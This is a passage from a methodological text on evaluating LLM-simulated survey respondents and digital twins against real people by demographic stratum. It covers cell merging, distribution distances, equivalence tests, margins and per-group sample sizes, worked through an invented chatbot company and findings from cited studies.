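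Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, more than the invented company has raters. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* crossed sex, race, education and religion as a US election survey recorded them. Only 395 of the 720 possible combinations occurred among the 6,475 respondents, with an average of about 16 people in each. If the company crossed its four groups with sex and three age bands, it would have 24 cells. The 100 raters in group D would be spread over six of them, about 17 per cell, which gives a standard error of 12 points. Kutzner and colleagues suggest crossing only the two or three attributes that matter most to the decision, where the sample allows it.

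### Merging small cells

Even a short list can leave some cells nearly empty, so the researcher needs a rule for merging them. Jia and colleagues crossed age, gender and type of household to draw their two samples of 500 people. According to their main text, they merged any cell with fewer than five eligible people into the nearest compatible one, but according to their appendix, they excluded such cells. The difference matters because only merging keeps those people in a stratum. In one of the samples, six people whose details were "other or unknown" received no place.

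A minimum of five people per stratum may be enough for sampling but is far too few for measuring a simulation's error. With five people, the standard error of a percentage near 50 is 22 points.

Merging can also hide the errors the comparison is meant to find, because opposite errors cancel. In the invented case, it would be natural to merge groups C and D, people who rarely or never use chatbots. The simulation is 11 points too high for C and 12 points too low for D. For the merged group, the human figure is 46.7 percent and the simulated figure is 50 percent. This 3.3-point error is only slightly larger than the standard error of 2.9 points, so chance could explain it, even though the simulation clearly failed for both groups.

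A good merging rule specifies the minimum cell size, the order in which to drop distinctions (age bands before chatbot use, say) and which cells count as neighbors. It should depend on the number of human respondents and never on the errors. Some groups should be exempt from merging because the decision depends on them. For the invented company, D should be exempt even if it then has too few raters for a verdict. Kutzner and colleagues ask researchers to keep empty cells in the table and flag them, so that readers can see which cells went unchecked.

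### Do the fine groups add up to the coarse ones?

If a model answers separately for "a woman" and for "a Hispanic Catholic woman with a degree", its answers for small groups, weighted by population share, may not average to its answers for the larger groups that contain them. A researcher can check this using only the population shares, without new human answers.

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* reports such a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, on one question about abortion and one about unauthorized immigrants. The researchers started with no persona, then added sex, race, education and religion one at a time. They weighted each small group's answers by its share of the survey and compared the totals.

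On abortion, no model's overall answers stayed consistent as the personas became more detailed. With up to three attributes, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, as did about half of the real respondents. Once the personas included religion, the most common answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. The more detailed personas therefore moved the overall results away from those of the real respondents.

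On immigration, the totals agreed much better, probably because three of the four models put more than 95 percent on a single answer in nearly every group. Only about 30 percent of the real groups were that united. A model that ignores the persona will pass this test perfectly, so passing is weak evidence for a simulation, though failing is a real problem.

These models are old, and a newer one may do better. If a model fails the test, its figure for a group depends on how many other attributes the personas mention, so the researcher has to decide what the personas will contain when choosing the strata. Digital twins don't need the test because their group results add up by construction.

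### Searching for groups that nobody expected

No list made in advance will contain every group for which a simulation fails. Researchers can search the results for others, as long as they use different data to confirm what they find. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassifies.

The invented company can divide its raters at random into two halves, each with 200 people from group A, 150 from B, 100 from C and 50 from D. It can search the first half freely. For example, it can subtract each rater's actual answer from the simulated chance of acceptance, then fit a small decision tree, a model that repeatedly splits people by their attributes, to find the groups where the difference is largest. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning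 problem that has no fast general solution, though ordinary prediction methods often work in practice. They search only groups that a simple rule can describe, because searching every possible group would mostly turn up chance patterns.

The company then writes down one or two groups from the search and tests only those, using the second half. This separate test is needed because, even with a perfect simulation, the largest error among 20 groups of 25 people in the first half would typically be about 21 points by chance. In the second half, the expected error for that same group would be zero.

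Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each half. A new group with 25 people in the second half has a standard error of about 10 points, so the company can confirm only a very large error, and a failure to confirm may just mean that the group was too small. The company may therefore want to collect a new sample for a promising group. It can still use all 1,000 raters for the groups it chose in advance. The company should also make the split only once, by a method fixed in advance, because anyone who can redraw the halves can keep doing so until a finding holds up. If raters judge several replies, all of a person's answers should go in the same half.

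### The dispute over demographic groups

Some researchers worry that working with demographic groups encourages stereotypes. Kutzner and colleagues cite Lin, who describes how models given a demographic label produce stereotyped and uniform answers. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* raises a similar concern, that simulated groups will differ more from each other, and vary less internally, than real ones.

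This objection applies mainly to putting labels in prompts. A researcher can leave ethnicity out of a digital twin's prompt and still compute the error for Hispanic adults from the panel's records. Demographic strata also reveal stereotyping. Pew Research Center found the World Cup error only by looking at Hispanic adults separately. Comparing only group averages can still miss flattening, though.

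A better argument against relying on demographic groups is that similar accuracy across them can be falsely reassuring. In the LISS study, accuracy was nearly equal across gender, age and household, so a reader might conclude that the personas worked equally well for everybody. The electric-car example shows how a simulation could do well in every demographic group and still be wrong about people who can't change their behavior. For most purposes, it seems best to keep a few demographic groups, each with a stated reason, and add one or two groups defined by what people can do or have done.

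## What to measure within each stratum

If the company only wants to know what share of group D accepts the replies, the stratum error is enough. But even when a group's stratum error is small, its simulated answers can be far too moderate or assigned to the wrong people. The company needs other measures to detect these problems.

### Shares and distributions

Pew Research Center asked its panelists and their twins, among other things, how favorably they viewed Israel. As before, each party includes people who lean towards it.

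| View of Israel (percent) | Democrats, simulated | Democrats, real | Republicans, simulated | Republicans, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very favorable | 0 | 3 | 18 | 20 |
| Somewhat favorable | 22 | 14 | 77 | 38 |
| Somewhat unfavorable | 68 | 37 | 4 | 27 |
| Very unfavorable | 9 | 44 | 0 | 14 |

Among Democrats, 77 percent of the twins and 81 percent of the people had an unfavorable view, so the stratum error is only −4 points. But more than half of the real critics chose "very unfavorable", and few of the twins did. The total variation distance, which Chidichimo and colleagues use in their group test, catches this because it covers every answer option $k$:

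$$\mathrm{TV}_g=\tfrac12\sum_k|s_{gk}-h_{gk}| .$$

For Democrats the distance is about 38 points, meaning that about 38 percent of the twins would have to change their answer to match the people. Chance would account for only a point or two in a group of more than a thousand. For Republicans the distance is 39 points, although the error in their unfavorable share is −37. A researcher who looked only at that share would conclude that the simulation works for Democrats and fails for Republicans. When there are only two options, as with accepting or rejecting a reply, the distance equals the absolute value of the stratum error.

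Total variation ignores the order of the options, so a twin who answers "very favorable" instead of "very unfavorable" counts no more than one who is off by a single step. The earth mover's distance counts the steps:

$$\mathrm{EMD}_g=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|S_{gk}-H_{gk}| ,$$

where $K$ is the number of options, and $S_{gk}$ and $H_{gk}$ are the simulated and human shares choosing option $k$ or an earlier one. It comes to 0.44 steps per person for Democrats and 0.53 for Republicans. It treats all steps as equally large and makes no sense for unordered options, such as a list of candidates.

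Neither distance shows the direction of the error, so the researcher also needs a signed difference in shares or in mean scores. With the options numbered from 1 to 4, the average Democratic twin scores 2.87 and the average Democrat 3.24, a difference of −0.37. A researcher who compared only means would miss a simulation that put everybody in the middle when people were split between the extremes.

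### Disagreement within a group

The variance ratio compares how much answers differ within a group:

$$R_g=\frac{\text{variance of simulated answers in } g}{\text{variance of human answers in } g} .$$

A ratio below 1 means the simulated people agree with one another too much. On the Israel question, the ratio is 0.45 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans.

For yes-or-no answers, the company has to compute the ratio separately for each reply. In the earlier example of flattening, where every simulated rater in group D accepts the same four replies out of ten, the variance across all ratings is 0.24 for both people and the simulation, so the ratio is 1. Within each reply, the variance is 0.24 for people and zero for the simulation, so the ratio is 0. Two raters per reply are enough to estimate the average within-reply variance over many replies, because the share of pairs who disagree estimates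 twice that variance.

A ratio near 1 is weak evidence, since a developer can reach it by adding random noise to the answers. It also doesn't show whether the simulation uses all the options. In Pew Research Center's synthetic surveys, 47 percent of the questions had at least one option that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys. Counting unused options is a simple check, but it works poorly in small groups. An option that 3 percent of a group would choose has a 5 percent chance of going unused among 100 people and a 47 percent chance among 25.

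### Matching people one by one

With digital twins, a researcher can also check whether each twin resembles its own person. The correlation across individuals, $r_g$, is high when the people with high scores have twins with high scores. It ignores the level, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every twin were too lenient by the same amount. The mean absolute error, which averages the size of the miss over the $n_g$ people in the group, catches that:

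$$\mathrm{MAE}_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}|s_i-h_i| .$$

Simulated answers usually match individual people's answers poorly. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies, the average correlation between people's responses and the model's simulations of them was 0.20.

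The share of exact matches is a popular measure, but it favors models that flatten the variation within a group. If 40 percent of the invented group D accepts a reply, a model that always answers "reject" is right 60 percent of the time. A model that answers "accept" at random 40 percent of the time is right only 52 percent of the time, although it simulates the group better.

The group a simulation serves worst can also depend on the measure. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. A person's discernment is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 74 respondents and had it predict the answers of the other 1,392.

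They measured accuracy in three ways. To compare distributions, they used the earth mover's distance for discernment. To compare individuals, they used the correlation and the mean absolute error. To check structure, they correlated discernment with twelve characteristics, such as age, education and skepticism, once in the human data and once in the simulated data. They then compared the human correlations $x$ with the simulated ones $y$ using Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if every pair is identical:

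$$\rho_c=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(y)+(\bar x-\bar y)^2} .$$

| Group | People | Earth mover's distance | Structure | Individual correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,392 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Independents | 812 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

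The simulation's mean absolute error is the same for conservatives as for the full sample, and slightly higher for liberals. But it reproduces the structure of conservatives' judgments far worse than that of any other group, so it is a poor guide to which conservatives are likely to believe false claims. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, likewise found that ChatGPT reproduced average opinions better than the relationships between opinions and demographics.

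The earth mover's distance can be worse in every group than in the total because opposite errors cancel when the groups are pooled, whereas the mean absolute error can't, because it is an average over people. Here the earth mover's distance is above the overall 0.17 in all three political groups. The individual correlation is also lower in each group than overall. That can happen when a simulation reproduces differences between the groups, which raises the overall correlation but not the correlation within a group.

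The fall in structure from 0.85 to 0.40 is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for conservatives runs from 0.00 to 0.65. Choi and colleagues call the gaps between groups suggestive. A correlation measured on 215 people has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for 1,392 people, and this noise lowers agreement even for a good simulation. The researchers could find out how much of the fall comes from group size by repeatedly drawing 215 people at random from the whole sample and recomputing the coefficient.

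### Gaps between groups

Often the purpose of a simulation is to compare groups. The error in the gap between groups $g$ and $j$ is the difference between their stratum errors:

$$(s_g-s_j)-(h_g-h_j)=e_g-e_j .$$

In the invented case, the real gap between groups C and D is 10 points, but the simulated gap is 33 because the simulation is too lenient for C and too strict for D. The real gap between B and C is also 10 points, but the simulated gap is 1. Comparing gaps misses any error that two groups share, so a simulation that is 12 points too high for both still gets the gap exactly right.

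Another measure, eta-squared, is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g w_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} ,$$

where $\bar y_g$ is the average answer in group $g$ and $\bar y$ the average for everyone. The researcher computes it separately for people and for the simulation. If the simulated value is much higher, the model treats membership as more decisive than it is. A similar value proves little, however. In the invented case the four groups explain 4.2 percent of the variation in people's answers and 4.9 percent in the simulated ones, although the simulation gets most of the gaps wrong.

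*When Synthetic Users Fail* applies this comparison to four models. The models answered questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey given only a person's demographics and, for the US survey, their politics. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the simulations. They explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among people, and up to 67 percent in the simulations. The results were similar with Cramér's V, a measure of association that also works for unordered answers.

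The study also estimates how such errors would affect someone choosing a group to target. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one in the US survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. The model misidentified the most extreme group in 50 percent of the US cases and 72 percent of the World Values cases. In 28 percent of the World Values cases, it produced a gap of at least 25 points where the real one was 10 or less.

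Some of this excess is probably noise. The human figures come from the full surveys, but each model answered for only about 100 people per question. With 100 answers and seven political categories, political category would seem to explain 6 percent of the variation on average even if it had no relation to the answers. On the US survey, the models' typical excess over the human value was only 3 to 10 percentage points. Small samples also inflate the average gap between the highest and lowest of several groups. But noise can't explain the largest errors. On whether the government should provide for people, education groups differed by under 5 points in the human data and by 74 in the simulation.

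Wang and colleagues instead found that differences between groups in their typical model were only about a fifth of their real size. One likely reason is that their personas included income, religion and race but not party or ideology, while some of the worst exaggerations in *When Synthetic Users Fail* involved political views. The models also differed, and Wang and colleagues' best open model kept 85 percent of the typical difference in one of the two surveys. A researcher therefore can't assume that a simulation will exaggerate differences or that it will shrink them.

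### Treatment effects

If the simulation has to predict how people will respond to a change, the quantity to check is the treatment effect in each group:

$$\tau_g=\bar y_{g,\text{treated}}-\bar y_{g,\text{untreated}} ,$$

computed once for people and once for the simulation. Accurate levels do not guarantee accurate effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns in its title against inferring one from the other. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models differ both in how strongly they respond to a treatment and in how much demographics change that response.

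Estimating an effect takes far more people than estimating a level equally precisely. Suppose the company shows half of each group a politer version of the replies. Group D then has 50 raters for each version, and the standard error of the effect on the acceptance rate is 9.8 points, twice that of the rate itself. The difference between the effects in D and A has a standard error of 10.8 points, so the company could detect only a very large difference.

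### Distances look worse in small groups

Chance inflates these distances, as it does the average size of the stratum errors. If the simulated distribution is exactly right and $n$ people answer, the expected total variation distance is roughly

$$\tfrac12\sum_k\sqrt{\frac{2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{\pi n}} ,$$

where $p_k$ is the true share choosing option $k$. With five equally likely answers, that is about 0.08 for 100 people and 0.025 for 1,000. If the invented company used a five-point scale, a perfect simulation would look about twice as far off in group D, with 100 raters, as in group A, with 400. Anyone who ranked the groups by distance would tend to find that the simulation serves small groups worst, whether or not it does.

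A standard bootstrap interval, made by resampling the respondents, does not remove this inflation, because every resample has its own chance differences. A safer method is to draw a random subsample of the same size from every group, repeat this many times and average the distances. Another option is to compare each distance with the distance expected between two groups of real people.

### The human reference band

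People's answers vary from one sample to another and when the same people are asked again. A human reference band gives the range of this variation, and the right way to build it depends on the measure.

The benchmark for group percentages and distributions is a second human sample of the same size. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) computes each of its distance measures between two equally large sets of people and calls the result the human floor. In the invented group D, the difference between two samples of 100 people would have a standard error of 6.9 points, so the band runs from −13.6 to +13.6. The simulation's error of −12 points lies inside this band, so a second survey of 100 people could easily have differed from the first by as much. This doesn't show that the simulation is right, because the simulated figure has no sampling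 noise of its own and lies outside the 95 percent interval for D. The simulation's error would also persist if the survey were repeated, whereas the difference between two human samples would vary in direction.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, build the band into the measure itself. They compare whole sets of answers to 100 questions, because a simulation can get every question right on average while combining the answers in ways that no real person does. For each real person in a demographic cell, they find the most similar simulated person and record the distance. They take the 95th percentile of these distances and divide it by the same figure for the distances between real people:

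$$\mathrm{RCG}=\frac{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{human}}} .$$

The comparison uses 100 real people and 100 simulated people in every cell, because the distance to the nearest match shrinks as the simulated group grows. When a separate human sample replaced the simulated people, the ratio averaged 1.00, as it should. Six models averaged between 1.20 and 1.37 on two US surveys. The human check needs 200 people in a cell, but only 203 of the 730 cells in one survey had that many.

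For individual matches, the band comes from asking the same people twice. On 68 questions analyzed in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), people's second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 0.82, and a model's predictions had an accuracy of 0.76. The model was therefore 0.06 below people's own consistency, compared with 0.24 below a perfect score. It also tended to do worse on questions that people answered inconsistently.

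Each group needs its own retest, because an average over everyone can hide differences in consistency. If group D answers less consistently than group A, the same accuracy means different things in the two groups. The interval between the two surveys also matters, because some people will really have changed their minds. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* uses retests after ten days and after two years, and treats human retest consistency as a lower bound on reliability for this reason.

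Retesting a model measures only how consistently it repeats its answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares this consistency in simulated respondents with a pooled human figure of 0.78. A model could score 1 on such a test by giving the same wrong answers every time.

### Simple baselines

A simulation should also do better than methods that need no language model. The simplest such method predicts the overall human percentage for every group. A demographic lookup table predicts each group's answers from those of similar people in a separate part of the human sample. In the invented case, the company could build the table from the answers of half its raters.

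| Group (all figures invented, in points) | Simulation's error | Error of using 60% for everyone | Average size of the table's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −10 | 2.6 |
| B | +2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| C | +11 | +10 | 4.0 |
| D | −12 | +20 | 5.5 |

This treats the human percentages as the true ones. For groups A and D, the simulation is clearly better than a single figure, but for group C the persona adds nothing. A table made from half the raters would usually beat the simulation in every group except B. In group D, that table needs only 50 people.

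*When Synthetic Users Fail* compares language models with simple baselines at predicting individual answers. On the US survey, a lookup table based on demographics predicted 58.9 percent of people's answers correctly. The best model tied with it, and a simple regression on the same demographics reached 62.2 percent. On the World Values Survey, all four models were 11 to 22 points below the table. Counting exact matches favors a table that always gives the most common answer, so the study also scored the probabilities the models gave to each option, and the table still did better.

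Kumagae and Kaneko used a cruder baseline, which draws each answer at random according to the human percentages, without accounting for relationships between answers. Under the study's main settings, all six models scored worse on its measure than this baseline did.

All these baselines use human answers to the questions the simulation is predicting, so they can't replace it on questions nobody has asked people yet. A model that is less accurate than the baselines may still be the best option for those questions. But if it is less accurate than a lookup table, that shows the simulation adds no information about people beyond what their demographics provide.

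### When the label does the work

A simulation can pass a comparison by group without using any information about the individuals it imitates. Wang and colleagues tested for this by simulating 1,000 people from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. Each prompt contained eight of a person's earlier answers and a profile with 15 details, such as age, income and religion. In the control, the researchers kept the person's answers but swapped in the profile of a randomly chosen respondent. They then grouped the simulated answers by the profile in the prompt and, separately, by the person's real attributes.

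The comparison covered 1,281 real differences between groups, each at least 5 points and larger than chance would explain. The typical model reproduced 36 percent of them when its answers were grouped by the profile in the prompt, and 12 percent when the same answers were grouped by people's real attributes. For example, the real share of people who owned stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account was 45 points higher among those with household incomes of $100,000 or more than among those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's answers, this gap was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt and 2 points when grouped by people's real income.

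A model given somebody's income can be expected to use it, and eight answers may not reveal much about income. A fairer comparison is with a regression, which Wang and colleagues trained on other people's answers and gave the same mixed information. When they grouped its predictions by real attributes, it reproduced 27 percent of the differences, so the earlier answers contained information that the models did not use. With the correct profiles, the regression reproduced 82 percent, compared with 42 percent for the typical model.

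Labels also work better for some questions than for others. With the correct profiles, the typical model reproduced 76 percent of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22 percent of the differences in their attitudes. For example, real Catholics were 34 points more likely than real atheists to say that providing an adequate retirement income is not the federal government's responsibility. In seven of the eleven models, simulated atheists were more likely than simulated Catholics to say so.

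A good result by group therefore shows only that the model can estimate the averages of those groups on those questions, which may be all the company needs. It does not show that a twin resembles its own person, or that the simulation will be right about members of a group who are unlike the rest. To test whether the twins' other details matter, the company can swap the line about chatbot use between the twins of daily users and the twins of people who have never used a chatbot. If the gap between the two groups fully reverses, the other details contribute little to it, and the company has no evidence that they would reveal a difference that the line does not suggest.

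The control is also relevant to whether a twin's prompt should include the group's attribute. When Wang and colleagues cut the profile to ten details, dropping religion and four others, the typical model reproduced 13 percent of the differences between religious groups, down from 23 percent. The regression still reproduced half of them. Leaving out the attribute can therefore give a better test of how well the model simulates the individual, but it may make the group averages less accurate.

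## Setting the margin and the number of people per stratum

Once the company has measured an error in a group, it has to decide whether the error is small enough. In a small group, finding no significant difference between the simulated and human figures is almost no evidence that they agree, because only a very large error would be significant. With 100 raters, a simulated figure has to be more than 9.6 points from group D's 40 percent to differ significantly at the usual 5 percent level. If the simulation's true error for D were 8 points, the company would have only a 37 percent chance of detecting it. With 25 raters the gap would have to exceed 19 points, so a company that relied on this test could make its simulation look better by asking fewer people.

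In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) generated synthetic patient records, trained models to predict 16 diseases, and compared the models' error rates between groups of patients. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points but was not significant for any disease. They calculated that the smallest age group had so few patients with the disease that they could have reliably detected only a gap of at least about 33 points. They therefore treat it as unresolved whether error rates differ by age, rather than concluding that they don't.

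### The equivalence test

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The researcher fixes a margin $m$, the largest stratum error that the intended use can tolerate, and presumes that the true error is at least that large until the data rule it out. This takes two one-sided tests. The first has to rule out an error of $-m$ or lower, and the second an error of $+m$ or higher:

$$\frac{e_g+m}{\mathrm{SE}}>1.645\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{m-e_g}{\mathrm{SE}}>1.645 .$$

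The number 1.645 appears because a normally distributed estimate lands that many standard errors above its true value only 5 percent of the time. Both conditions hold exactly when

$$|e_g|+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}<m ,$$

which is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the error to lie entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. A simulation whose true error is at or beyond the margin will pass at most 5 percent of the time. The researcher doesn't have to correct for running two tests, because the simulation must pass both.

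Suppose the invented company sets a margin of 8 points.

| Group (all figures invented, in points) | Stratum error | 1.645 × standard error | Sum | Result at ±8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 3.8 | 7.8 | Pass |
| B | +2 | 4.7 | 6.7 | Pass |
| C | +11 | 5.8 | 16.8 | Fail |
| D | −12 | 8.1 | 20.1 | Fail |
| Everyone | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Pass |

The third column shows the precision floor, the smallest margin that any simulation could pass with that many raters. In group D it is 8.1 points. Even a simulation that gave exactly 40 percent for D would have failed, and the company could have worked this out before running the model.

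Failing the test does not prove that the error is larger than the margin. The 90 percent interval for C's error runs from 5.2 to 16.8 points, and for D's from −20.1 to −3.9. Both intervals exclude zero but include errors that the company could tolerate. A's pass is not very secure either. If the simulation's true error for A is 4 points, A would pass again with a fresh sample of 400 raters only about 54 percent of the time.

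### Where the margin comes from

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, ask researchers to derive the margin from the intended use and to fix it in advance, in the units of the quantity they compare. They acknowledge that there is no general method for turning the consequences of a wrong decision into a margin, but it is easy to do for a simple decision. Suppose the company will open its chatbot to a group if the simulated acceptance rate is at least 50 percent, and would regret doing so if the real rate were below 42 percent. The simulation can then overestimate the acceptance rate by at most 8 percentage points.

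An error in the other direction would instead lead the company to keep the chatbot from people who would have accepted its replies. If the company cared only about leniency, it would need only the second of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test. Group D would pass that test because the upper end of its interval, −3.9, is far below +8. But a simulation that was exactly right about D would fail it because of the precision floor. The company has to decide which directions matter before it sees the errors, or it will be tempted to drop whichever test the simulation fails.

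Some researchers instead set the margin by a rule of thumb, such as half a standard deviation of the human answers. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares two models' audio settings, which listeners rated on a five-point scale. The rule would have allowed a difference of 0.44 points, but the study used a stricter margin of 0.25. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed as equivalent, though they would not have passed at 0.2. The rule is far too generous for acceptance rates. When half of the raters accept, half a standard deviation is 25 percentage points, and the invented simulation would pass in all four groups at that margin.

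A third approach bases the margin on how much people differ from one another. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) measures the gap in agreement between two sets of human annotators and multiplies it by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. Omar and colleagues let the margin grow with human disagreement. This approach avoids requiring a model to be more consistent than people are. But the resulting margin doesn't depend on how large an error the user can tolerate, and it can be much too wide. In simulated data, Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random answers began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they advise against using their test when agreement is under 0.2.

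This kind of margin also sets different standards for different groups. In the test on chatbot safety, Latinx annotators agreed with one another more than any other group did, so a model was allowed to reduce their agreement by about 0.075, compared with 0.086 for White annotators. The models that failed in the Latinx group failed narrowly, and the tighter margin may have contributed.

The human reference band would be a particularly bad margin for a small group. It extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side, so it exceeds the precision floor however few people answer. A simulation would pass whenever its error was below about 1.1 standard errors. That limit is 5.5 points with D's 100 raters and 11 points with 25, so the company would again make the test easier to pass by asking fewer people.

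### How many people each group needs

To make a margin passable at all, the number of people $n$ has to satisfy

$$n>\left(\frac{1.645}{m}\right)^2 p(1-p),$$

with $m$ written as a proportion. This is only a minimum. A group that barely exceeds it will pass only if the human sample happens to land almost exactly on the simulated figure. To give a perfect simulation an 80 percent chance of passing, the researcher replaces 1.645 with 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927. The table gives the numbers for a share near 50 percent.

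| Margin (points) | To be passable at all | 80% chance of passing, true error zero | 80% chance of passing, true error 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | over 750 | about 2,400 | about 15,500 |
| ±5 | over 270 | about 860 | about 1,700 |
| ±8 | over 105 | about 335 | about 440 |
| ±10 | over 65 | about 215 | about 250 |

As the last column shows, even a small true error can greatly increase the number of people needed per group, because that number depends on the distance between the error and the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which plans tests of whether a compressed model is as accurate as the original, points out that the required sample grows without limit as the error approaches the margin. Its formula for a true difference of zero uses 0.842 where the table uses 1.282, and would give about 620 people for a 5-point margin. With that many people, a perfect simulation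 would pass only about 60 percent of the time, because sampling error in the human data can go in either direction.

Omar and colleagues found a similar need for larger samples when they simulated tests of whether a model can replace an annotator. Their equivalence test passed models exactly as noisy as the human annotators in 7 percent of runs with 100 items, 36 percent with 200 and 52 percent with 300. Their one-sided test passed 88 percent of models with only 100 items, but those models were less noisy than people, which makes passing easier. These sample sizes count rated items rather than people, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table. They still suggest that a researcher who needs a two-sided verdict should expect to need a sample several times as large.

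Testing a simulated treatment effect takes even more people. Shao and colleagues calculate that a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, which is 5 points for a share near 50 percent, requires more than about 540 people in each condition of an experiment. To test an effect within one stratum at that margin, the company would need more than about 1,080 raters in that stratum. Shao and colleagues also examined an experiment on group discussions with 70 groups in each condition. An AI facilitator led the groups to bring up 2.9 more facts on average, but the precision floor was 1.33 facts, nearly half the effect.

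Crossing attributes soon leaves too few people in many groups, even in a very large sample. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used data from about 50,000 patients to compare two models that predict deaths in intensive care. The sample had enough patients for an adequate test in 75 percent of the groups defined by one attribute, 31 percent of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three.

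Having each rater judge several replies is a cheaper way to lower the floor, although 100 raters judging five replies each provide less information than 500 raters judging one each. If the correlation between two verdicts from the same rater is 0.2, the 500 verdicts are worth about 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 278 independent ones, and D's floor falls from 8.1 to 4.8 points. At that correlation, verdicts from 100 raters could never be worth more than 500 independent ones, however many replies each rater judged.

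### Dividing the raters among the groups

The company's proportional sample is good for estimating the total but includes the fewest people from the smallest group. The company could instead have recruited 250 people from each group and weighted each group by its population share when computing the total.

| Group (all figures invented, in points) | Floor, proportional | Floor, 250 each | Error plus floor, 250 each | Chance that a perfect simulation passes at ±8, proportional | Same, 250 each |
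|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 94% | 74% |
| B | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 76% | 65% |
| C | 5.8 | 5.2 | 16.2 | 46% | 62% |
| D | 8.1 | 5.1 | 17.1 | 0% | 65% |

Using equal groups makes the total only slightly less precise, raising its standard error from 1.5 to 1.6 points. The main drawback is that group A now fails at 8.8, although the simulation is the same. But a good simulation could now pass the test for group D. For a company that wants to attract newcomers, that probably matters more than a secure result for daily users.

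The company could also keep the original 1,000 raters and recruit another 150 for D. This takes 15 percent more interviews, but it gives D the same floor of 5.1 points, and A still passes. If the company can afford neither option, it should describe D as untested at this margin. Widening the margin until D can pass would mean accepting an error the company had already decided it couldn't tolerate.

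### More simulated answers cannot replace people

When the human and simulated samples are independent, the standard error of the stratum error combines the uncertainty of both:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{simulated}}^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{human}}^2}.$$

If the company draws only 100 simulated answers for group D, the smallest passable margin is 10.9 points. With 10,000 simulated answers it is 8.1, and with a million it is still 8.1, because the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the 100 people. Shao and colleagues make the same point about their own comparisons, in which anyone who needs a margin below the floor needs a better human study. (Using human answers to correct a simulated estimate is a separate task.)

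In the unreviewed preprint *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) argues that a well-calibrated model could stand in for many human experiments. Yang divides a model's error into parts that shrink with more training data and a bias that remains if the type of model stays the same. The user still has to compare the model with people to estimate that bias.

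Digital twins offer one way around the floor. If the company compares each person with their own twin, on the same reply, some of the luck in who was recruited and which replies they saw cancels out. For yes-or-no answers with a small average error, the standard error becomes approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}\approx\sqrt{p_d/n},$$

where $p_d$ is the share of people whose twin gives a different answer. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses this formula to compare two models on the same test items.

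The gain from pairing depends on how often the twins' answers match those of their people. Suppose each twin in group D gives one answer and 40 percent of the twins accept. If their answers are unrelated to those of the real people, 48 percent of the pairs will disagree and the standard error will be 6.9 points, worse than the 4.9 points from human sampling alone. The two errors are equal when 24 percent of the pairs disagree, so pairing is better than a precise group average only if more than 76 percent of the twins match their people. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, people repeated their own answers 82 percent of the time. Even if the twins in group D matched their people that often, the floor would fall only from 8.1 to 7.0 points.

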